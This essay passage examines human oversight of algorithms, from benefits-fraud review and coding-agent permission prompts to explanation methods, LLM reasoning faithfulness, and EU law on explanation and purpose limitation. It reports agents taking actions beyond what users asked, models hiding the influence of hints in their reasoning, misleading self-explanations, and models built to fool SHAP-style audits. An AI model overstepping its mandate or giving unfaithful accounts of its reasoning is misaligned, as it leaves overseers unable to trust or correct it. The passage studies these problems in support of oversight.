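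Time pressure has a more obvious remedy, which is to give people more time or fewer cases. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that time pressure was one of the factors that determined how closely they checked an AI agent's work. An employer that can't afford more hours can at least direct how people use the hours they have. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked an AI system's marking felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses than about checking every answer. The workshops didn't set out to measure whether the experts would also catch more errors that way.

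Overseers may also lack the skill to catch errors. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an impossible task to oversee a machine that does the job better than the overseer. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, and people who stop doing the work get worse at it over time. Training helps with some of these problems but doesn't eliminate automation bias.

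Feedback might also help, and participants in the Commission's experiment complained that they got none. The benefits office could easily give a caseworker feedback on the flags she upholds, because an investigation follows and usually shows whether she was right. But nobody investigates the flags she overturns, so she never learns if she let a bad claim through. The office would have to investigate a random sample of overturned flags to find out.

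Human overseers can also be blamed for a system's errors. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom the police wrongly arrested after a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy such an unreliable system.

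Fear of blame may also distort reviews. A caseworker who overturns a flag on a fraudulent claim may be named in an audit. If she upholds a flag on a valid claim, the tenant suffers and the office may never count it as her error. A cautious employee will therefore uphold too many flags. Green proposes holding agency leaders and suppliers responsible for choosing the system. This seems fair to the staff, though he offers no evidence that it would make their reviews more accurate.

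### Reviewing 500 flags a month

Suppose the invented office gives two reviewers a combined 40 hours a month to examine the 500 flags, or 4.8 minutes per flag, including opening the file. Suppose also that they overturn 60% of the 350 wrong flags, which is better than much of the evidence above suggests, and 10% of the 150 correct ones.

| | Wrong flags (valid claims) | Right flags (wrongly paid claims) | Total |
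|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Overturned by the reviewers | 210 | 15 | 225 |
| Pursued | 140 | 135 | 275 |

The reviewers make a real improvement by sparing 210 people an investigation. But slightly more than half of the tenants the office pursues still have valid claims. The reviewers also let 15 wrongly paid claims go, so the office now misses 65 instead of 50.

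A high overturn rate doesn't show that reviewers are overturning the right flags, though a manager would probably judge them by it. The reviewers here overturn 45% of flags. If they picked that 45% at random, the office would still pursue 275 people, about 190 of them wrongly. Some regulators rightly warn that a reviewer who almost never disagrees is only rubber-stamping. But to find out whether reviewers who often disagree are overturning the right flags, the office has to check their decisions against known outcomes.

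Reviewers see only the claims the model flags, so however careful they are, they won't find the 50 wrongly paid claims it missed. Those are among 9,500 unflagged claims, or one in every 190. At 4.8 minutes a claim, a reviewer reading unflagged files at random would spend about 15 hours for each one she found, even if she recognised every one. Reading a small random sample each month is still useful for estimating how much the model misses, but it won't recover much money.

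### Approving what an agent does

Many AI coding agents ask a person for permission before they run commands, change files or fetch something from the internet. This gives the person direct control, because nothing happens until they agree. But people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

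Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests made by the company's coding agent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Users are clearly willing to refuse some things, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

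To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

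The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was defending a commercial decision when it published these figures, because it was making the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful with their employer's database. The company's data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the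 two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Ordinary users did considerably better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

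| Who decided | Requests per person | Overstepping actions approved when the user was asked | Overstepping actions blocked in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Standing rules surprisingly did worst, although they seem a sensible way to give people control without wearing them out. This was mainly because participants rarely used them to settle anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the other groups, but writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already set the limits. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because Yan recruited some of the third group later and its members saw requests only in categories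 they had left open. An organisation can't find out whether oversight works by asking the overseers, since participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few would mind. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

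This group blocked 60% of the overstepping actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks and the people differed, but two other differences probably matter a good deal. More than a third of the requests in Yan's simulation overstepped, whereas Anthropic's testers met one planted command among possibly dozens of routine ones, and it is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Yan also described each action in plain language, while the testers had to read a command.

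The second difference shows up in complaints from users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

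The natural remedy for rare errors is to ask people about fewer, more important things. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several coding agents that act freely inside a sandbox and interrupt the user only when they need to go outside it. Another way is to ask people to approve the whole plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them. But a plan also gives people more to object to, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step in one.

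### One person, many agents

Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers each supervised one agent, so we can only infer what happens when someone supervises several. Suppose an engineer runs ten agents and each asks permission 50 times a day, a made-up but plausible figure. She would receive 500 requests a day, as many as the benefits office has flags in a month. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have less than a minute for each. She would reach the point where Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands within the first hour, instead of at the end of the day as she would with one agent.

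She would also understand less of what she was approving. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners judge a request partly by whether it fits the task. Deleting a folder may be right for one agent's job and disastrous for another's. An overseer who switches between ten jobs has to recall what each agent is supposed to be doing every time she switches. If she can't, she lacks the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

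The overseer will have to stop approving actions one by one and supervise in other ways. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study already set limits in advance, watch agents while they run, and review finished work. Reviewing afterwards is fine for code she can discard. It comes too late for a message an agent has sent or a record it has permanently deleted, so those are the actions worth interrupting her for.

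An automated check can take over most of the rest, but the engineer will still have to step in sometimes. Anthropic's version returns to manual approval after it has blocked an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The engineer then has to judge the most troublesome sessions without having followed what the agent was doing.

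## What can an explanation of an algorithm show, and does it help people keep control?

A caseworker with five minutes to review a flag, or an engineer with less than one to review a command, could judge it better if she knew why the algorithm produced it. This is one reason charters promise explainable algorithms. But "explainable" can mean at least three things, and an organisation may deliver one when readers of its charter expected another.

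An explanation of an algorithm can show how the system works in general, including what data it uses and how often it is wrong. It can also give the grounds for one result, such as the flag on the tenant's claim, or show her what would have changed that result. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, follows engineers in calling an explanation of the whole system *global* and an explanation of a single decision *local*. Engineers call a local explanation of what would have changed the result a *counterfactual explanation*.

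The caseworker may get most from a global explanation, because it would include the fact that seven flags in ten are wrong, which no explanation of a single flag contains. But the tenant wants to know about her own claim. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *The principles to follow* to give people "a truthful and meaningful explanation". Besides how the model works, it expects organisations to explain who is responsible for a decision and what they did to make the system fair and safe.

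### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. Computer scientists call such models interpretable. A fraud model, for example, might consist of four if-then rules, or a table of points that a caseworker could add up by hand. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. People usually use a separate method to explain a black box after the fact, which is called a post hoc explanation.

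Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use readable models instead of post hoc explanations of black boxes when the stakes are high. One of her reasons is that a post hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful to the black box, because a perfectly faithful one could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

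An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending that was at issue in *Loomis*. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler formula that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula containing race can match the outputs of a model that never used it. The formula was therefore poor evidence of what COMPAS computes. This doesn't make COMPAS fair, since a score can disadvantage a group without using race.

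Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate than black boxes, at least for data that come in meaningful columns. Many people accept black boxes because they believe this. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and the team gained much more from being able to read its models, which exposed mistakes in the data.

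One reply is that Rudin's claim about accuracy applies only to some systems. Data on benefit claims comes in meaningful columns, but nobody has a readable model that can match the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she thinks engineers can build some of it into image models without losing accuracy. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve those ends in other ways. A readable fraud model also has a drawback, because a cheat who learns its four rules can tailor his claim to get past them.

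For the benefits office, Rudin's advice still looks like the right place to start. The office could ask the software company how many more wrongly paid claims its black box finds than a short list of rules would. If it finds only five more a month, the office would give up a lot of clarity for little benefit. The company may not volunteer the comparison because, as Rudin points out, it is hard to see how anyone would profit from a simple model that is open to all.

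### Shares and counterfactuals

If the office does buy a black box, the explanations that come with it will often list the share that each detail of a claim contributed to the score. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. SHAP treats the details of the claim as the players and the score as the proceeds.

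Suppose a claim has n details, and write v(S) for the score when the model knows only the details in the set S. The share of detail i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The right-hand bracket is the amount that i adds to the score when the model already has the details in S. The left-hand bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those details come before i. A detail's share is therefore the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the model could be given the details.

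In an invented example, a claim has two details: a recent change of income and a recent change of address. The claim's risk score is 0.05 when neither is known, 0.20 with only the income change, 0.10 with only the address change, and 0.45 with both.

| Order of revealing the details | Income change adds | Address change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then address | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
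| Address, then income | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average (the share) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between the starting score of 0.05 and the final score of 0.45. Made separately, the two changes would add 0.15 and 0.05. The other 0.20 comes from making them together, and Shapley's formula splits it equally between them.

Suppose the office flags every claim that scores 0.30 or more. This claim would score 0.10 without the income change and 0.20 without the address change, so removing either change would clear it. The tenant couldn't work this out from the shares. If she subtracted the address share of 0.15 from 0.45, she would get 0.30 and conclude that the office would have flagged her anyway. If the office recorded the change of address by mistake, she would learn from the counterfactual explanation that correcting this one entry is enough,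 whereas the shares would lead her to think that her income is the main problem.

For simplicity, the example treats a claim with the address change left out as a claim from someone who hasn't moved. SHAP software usually fills in a missing detail with values from other people's records and averages the results, so the scores used to calculate the shares may differ from what any real claimant would get.

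Counterfactuals can mislead too, especially when people treat them as advice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her she would need $14,000. She might plan to save for two years and reapply, assuming that $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 can't count against her. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

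Günther and colleagues found a similar problem in SHAP. They plotted the share for age in a model that predicts heart disease, and among similar patients the share appeared to rise with age. But when they varied one patient's age alone, the predicted risk fell as age rose. Changing one detail can alter the shares of all the others, and a plot for age doesn't show that. Shares behave as people expect only in an *additive* model, where each detail has the same effect whatever the other details are. The invented claim isn't additive, because the address change adds 0.05 on its own and 0.25 after the income change.

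### Explanations that disagree or deceive

Different methods can explain the same output differently, even when the arithmetic is correct. If the office measures what each change in the invented claim adds to the score on its own, the figure is 0.15 for income and 0.05 for address. If it measures how far the score falls when it removes each change, the figures are 0.35 and 0.25. With SHAP, they are 0.25 and 0.15. The office could truthfully describe any of the three address figures as the address's contribution, and a supplier that wanted to make the address look unimportant could choose the method that gives 0.05.

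Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that leading methods often give conflicting explanations, and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the conflicts.

A dishonest supplier could choose a convenient explanation method or, worse, build a model that fools the method. SHAP and similar methods feed a model artificial inputs and measure how its output changes, and many of those inputs look unlike any real case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes models built to recognise the artificial inputs. The models discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations pointed to harmless details. The explanations alone would not reveal the discrimination. Auditors would need enough access to test the model on real cases or look inside it.

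Günther and colleagues would keep post hoc explanations but require the provider to state what a reader may conclude from each. Their sample "explanation card", based on old German credit data, tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It adds that this advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in her job or dependants may alter the decision. To write such a card, the provider has to test how the model behaves on cases close to hers. Their card for a SHAP plot includes limits on how far the prediction could move, and if these are very wide, the reader knows not to rely on the plot.

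This is a sensible answer to Rudin where an office can't avoid a black box. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model if and only if it holds throughout some region around the applicant or around the suggested change. But they leave to future studies whether the cards reduce misunderstanding. The cards also depend on an honest provider, since the applicant can't check the region herself.

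### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its output in ordinary words. If a user asks a chatbot why it called a claim suspicious, it will give a fluent reason. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models with downloadable weights. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases.

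Another approach is to test whether the answer depends on each written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this for 16 leading models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be correct, just as a person who already knows the answer to an easy sum can write out correct working. So an overseer who approves an answer because the steps look sound may be checking something that had no influence on it.

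Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first model would judge a slightly different person, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the gain as a proportion of the greatest possible improvement:

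gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 25%, because the explanation would have removed a quarter of the errors. Mayne and colleagues measured gains ranging from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

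But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Across the experiments, though, the misleading explanations did not mainly conceal social bias. In income predictions, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, and no more common when they differed in sex or race.

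The predictors in this experiment were language models, so a caseworker might benefit less. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation when someone repeats a question. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually decides. Written reasoning also does not necessarily become more revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

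Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model instead of relying on the model's own account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The research could therefore expose a plausible but false explanation. But the team reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the analysis took specialists. The method is useful to people who investigate models, but it doesn't yet give an office a routine way to produce a complete and reliable reason for each decision.

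### Do people decide better with an explanation?

Even a truthful explanation helps people keep control only if it helps them make better decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

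In the invented benefits office example, reviewers overturn 60% of the 350 wrong flags. If persuasive explanations reduced this to 50%, the office would investigate 35 more people with valid claims every month.

Readable models don't necessarily help people catch mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the estimate. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a reason to doubt that caseworkers would catch more errors if they were given a readable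 model. Engineers and critics may still be able to find faults in one when they have time to study it, as Rudin claims.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers found that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the effort of accepting it. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to verify, people accepted wrong advice less often.

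A caseworker can't verify an address share of 0.15, but if she is told that the model used a change of address recorded on 3 May, she can check the file to see whether the tenant moved. The office would probably do better to list the data behind each flag than to print the shares. It should also show the list to the tenant, who knows whether she moved.

### The right to an explanation

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives the tenant a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars also doubted whether such a right would be effective, because the relevant rules apply only to "solely" automated decisions.

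In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU largely settled whether the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

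On 27 February 2025 the Court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

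The words "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the judgment to satisfy. SHAP shares summarise a model's behaviour without describing its procedure, and a language model's account of its own decision may describe something that never happened. The Court of Justice of the EU didn't discuss either technique, so other courts will have to decide how closely an explanation must match the procedure used. Counterfactuals have an advantage because the organisation can run the model again with the changed data and confirm that the result changes.

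Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. The Court rejected secrecy as a blanket excuse, and ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This could also help establish whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to release its formula and a year of other people's scores, so that the woman could check her own. A court or authority could do this without showing her the material, if it has the time and the skill.

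The tenant's right to an explanation depends on how the office uses its model. If a flag stops her payment before anyone has looked at it, she can very probably demand an explanation now. If a caseworker examines each flag and really decides, the decision is no longer solely automated, and she may lose that right. So by improving its oversight, the office could weaken her right to know why it suspected her.

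Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of this gap. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right to an explanation applies even when a person takes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The office would then owe her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

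The article doesn't expressly require the office to tell her what would have changed the result. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. That seems too pessimistic for offices where people make the final decisions, since the GDPR right often doesn't cover those decisions. A bigger obstacle may be the office's dependence on its supplier. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a high-risk system's output, and Günther and colleagues suggest that an office could build its explanations from cards supplied under that article.

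It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, applies the Act from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, which don't include Article 86. But the postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so the office could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules start in December 2027. It may be able to wait even longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when those rules start, unless the design changes significantly before then.

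*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the law needs decisions to be justified more than it needs algorithms to be explained. Suppose the office truthfully tells the tenant that her new income and new address together pushed her score over the threshold. She could still ask why finding a job and moving house should make anyone suspect her of fraud. To justify the check, the office would have to show how often claims with both changes are wrongly paid, and why that rate is high enough to hold up her rent.

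## What does it mean to limit an AI system to a stated purpose?

Even if the benefits office can justify checking the tenant's claim, that doesn't justify giving her fraud score to her landlord. A reason that justifies one use of a system rarely justifies another, so some charters promise to limit each system to a stated purpose.

Limiting an AI system to a stated purpose is a form of human control because people decide in advance what the system is for, and any new use needs a new decision. Without that limit, people can gradually lose control over which tasks they delegate. For example, someone in the debt recovery team asks for a fraud model's scores, a colleague sends a spreadsheet, and within a year the office relies on the model for a task that nobody chose to give it. The limit doesn't make the model better at its original task. Its strength also depends on the procedure for changing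 it, since a purpose that the director can rewrite whenever she likes restrains only her staff.

### Data, models and uses

An organisation can set a limited purpose for its data, for a model trained on that data, or for its use of the model. Each limit leaves gaps that the others could fill.

| Limit on | In the benefits office | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The office uses claims records only to handle housing claims | The software company sells landlords a model that learned from the records, without passing on any record |
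| Model | Whoever holds the fraud model uses it only to find wrongly paid claims | The office trains a different model on the same records |
| Use | The office uses fraud scores only to choose claims for checking | Another customer of the software company uses the same model to choose tenants |

The CJEU's promise to use each system "only for the intended purpose" limits how the system is used. In EU law, the GDPR limits data and the AI Act attaches duties to uses, but neither does much to limit the model itself. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 paper by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, proposed to close this gap.

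### The GDPR's rule and its compatibility test

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. The organisation therefore has to decide on the purpose by the time it collects the data, and the purpose can't be too vague. Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2013, under an earlier law with the same wording, that "improving users' experience" would usually not be specific enough.

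Under this rule, an organisation may still use the data for a new purpose if the person consents, if a law authorises it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible if the organisation has suitable safeguards. For other new purposes, Article 6(4) lists five factors that the organisation must consider when judging compatibility.

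Suppose the benefits office wants to reuse its claims data to predict which tenants will fall into debt. It might offer those tenants free debt advice or warn their landlords.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Offering debt advice | Warning landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Fairly close, since both help people keep their homes | Weak, since the office collected the data to help tenants pay rent |
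| Context, including the relationship with the people concerned | Tenants had to hand over the data to get their rent paid | The same, and few would expect a landlord to learn of it |
| Nature of the data | Mostly income and household details, but some entries may reveal an illness | The same |
| Possible consequences | An unwelcome letter, or no letter for someone who needed one | A refused tenancy or an eviction |
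| Safeguards | Only debt advisers see the names | Few, because the office can't control what landlords do with a name |

The article doesn't specify how much each factor counts. The advice plan would probably pass if the office left out health data and kept the predictions away from the fraud team. The landlord plan would almost certainly fail. If the office only wanted to forecast how many tenants will need help next winter, it could rely on the exception for statistics, as long as it didn't use the results to make decisions about individuals. The same model could serve all three plans, so examining the model alone wouldn't show which plans are lawful.

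Even for the advice plan, the office must tell tenants about the new purpose before it starts. Their consent would be a doubtful basis for the predictions, because people who depend on the office for their rent may not feel free to refuse. A law authorising the predictions would be a firmer basis, and elected legislators would then make the decision.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's rule "rather toothless" in practice, partly because organisations apply the compatibility test to themselves, using criteria the two consider insubstantial. In the example, the director who wants the debt predictions also decides whether they are compatible. A data protection authority can overrule her, but it may never hear of the plan.

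### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act's equivalent is the *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends for a system, including its context and conditions. The definition covers what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a company that advertises fraud detection would struggle to argue that it had supplied only a filing tool.

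The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk. The provider also tests the system for that purpose, so a deployer who uses it for something else can't rely on those tests. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that a provider could state a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk duties. They want a supervisory authority to decide the purpose after considering what else people could do with the system.

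Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The same happens if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Substantial modifications include changes to the purpose that the provider assessed.

Suppose the office adapts the fraud model to predict debt and uses the predictions to decide who gets a hardship grant. The system would still be high-risk because it affects who receives public benefits. Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the office would have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The software company would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would have to give the office information and reasonable technical access.

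If the office used the predictions only to send leaflets about debt advice, these duties might not apply, because sending a leaflet doesn't decide anyone's benefits. But an authority could argue that predicting debt amounts to assessing creditworthiness, which is also on the high-risk list.

Article 25 lets the office change the purpose as long as it takes responsibility for the result. It doesn't require anyone to check whether the new purpose suits the data the model learned from. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep track of why the personal data used in training was originally collected. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier pointed out about a draft of that article that knowing the original purpose doesn't oblige the provider to respect it.

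### Models without a particular purpose

This scheme works best for products that do one task. The general-purpose model behind a chatbot can do so many tasks that a statement of its purpose rules out very few uses.

New uses also take almost no effort. Suppose the benefits office gives its staff a chatbot for drafting letters, and a caseworker pastes in a claim and asks whether it looks suspicious. Her one question changes the system's purpose without involving an engineer or manager. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems, so if the office made a practice of this, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document a system built on a model another company trained. If the chatbot's supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the supplier wouldn't have to hand over its documentation.

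The AI Act regulates general-purpose models themselves more by scale than by purpose. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find it implausible that one number could capture so many kinds of social harm. An employer could do a lot of damage with a small model that estimates from someone's voice whether she is depressed, even though the model would fall far below the threshold.

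They also feared that an exemption for openly published models would encourage developers to release risky ones. The final Act partly addresses this, because the exemption for open-source systems no longer applies once someone puts one to a high-risk use, though many people may have copied the model by then.

### A purpose for each model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier build their proposal around an imagined research group at a university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer anonymised records and voice recordings, and the group trains a model that predicts depression and anxiety from speech. It then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline. Alternatively, the group shares the anonymised recordings and the insurer trains its own model. They also warn that employers could use such predictions to screen job applicants.

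The patients agreed to help psychiatric medicine, but under existing rules that purpose can stop being binding early, because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data or a model that contains no personal data. The GDPR applies again when an employer runs the model on an applicant's voice, because the prediction is about her, but by then the patients' agreement no longer restricts anyone. The applicant has rights over her own recording, but she will probably consent if refusing means losing her chance of the job.

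The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Voices are hard to anonymise, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so authorities have to judge each case. Still, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a real example in which UK Biobank, a large British health study, shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

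Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the GDPR's approach of giving individuals rights over their own data can't solve this. Recordings donated by a few hundred patients can be used to train a model that estimates the mental health of anyone with a recorded voice, including people who were never asked. They regard owning such a model as a form of power over those people, which the law should limit before anyone uses it.

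Under their rule for models, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The matching rule for datasets would let developers train on a dataset only if they can prove its original purpose and the model will be used only for that purpose. This would apply even to anonymous data. The hospital could then share its model for psychiatric treatment, but the insurer and the employer couldn't use it at all, even as a hidden component of a larger system.

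The proposed checks become stricter as the risk rises:

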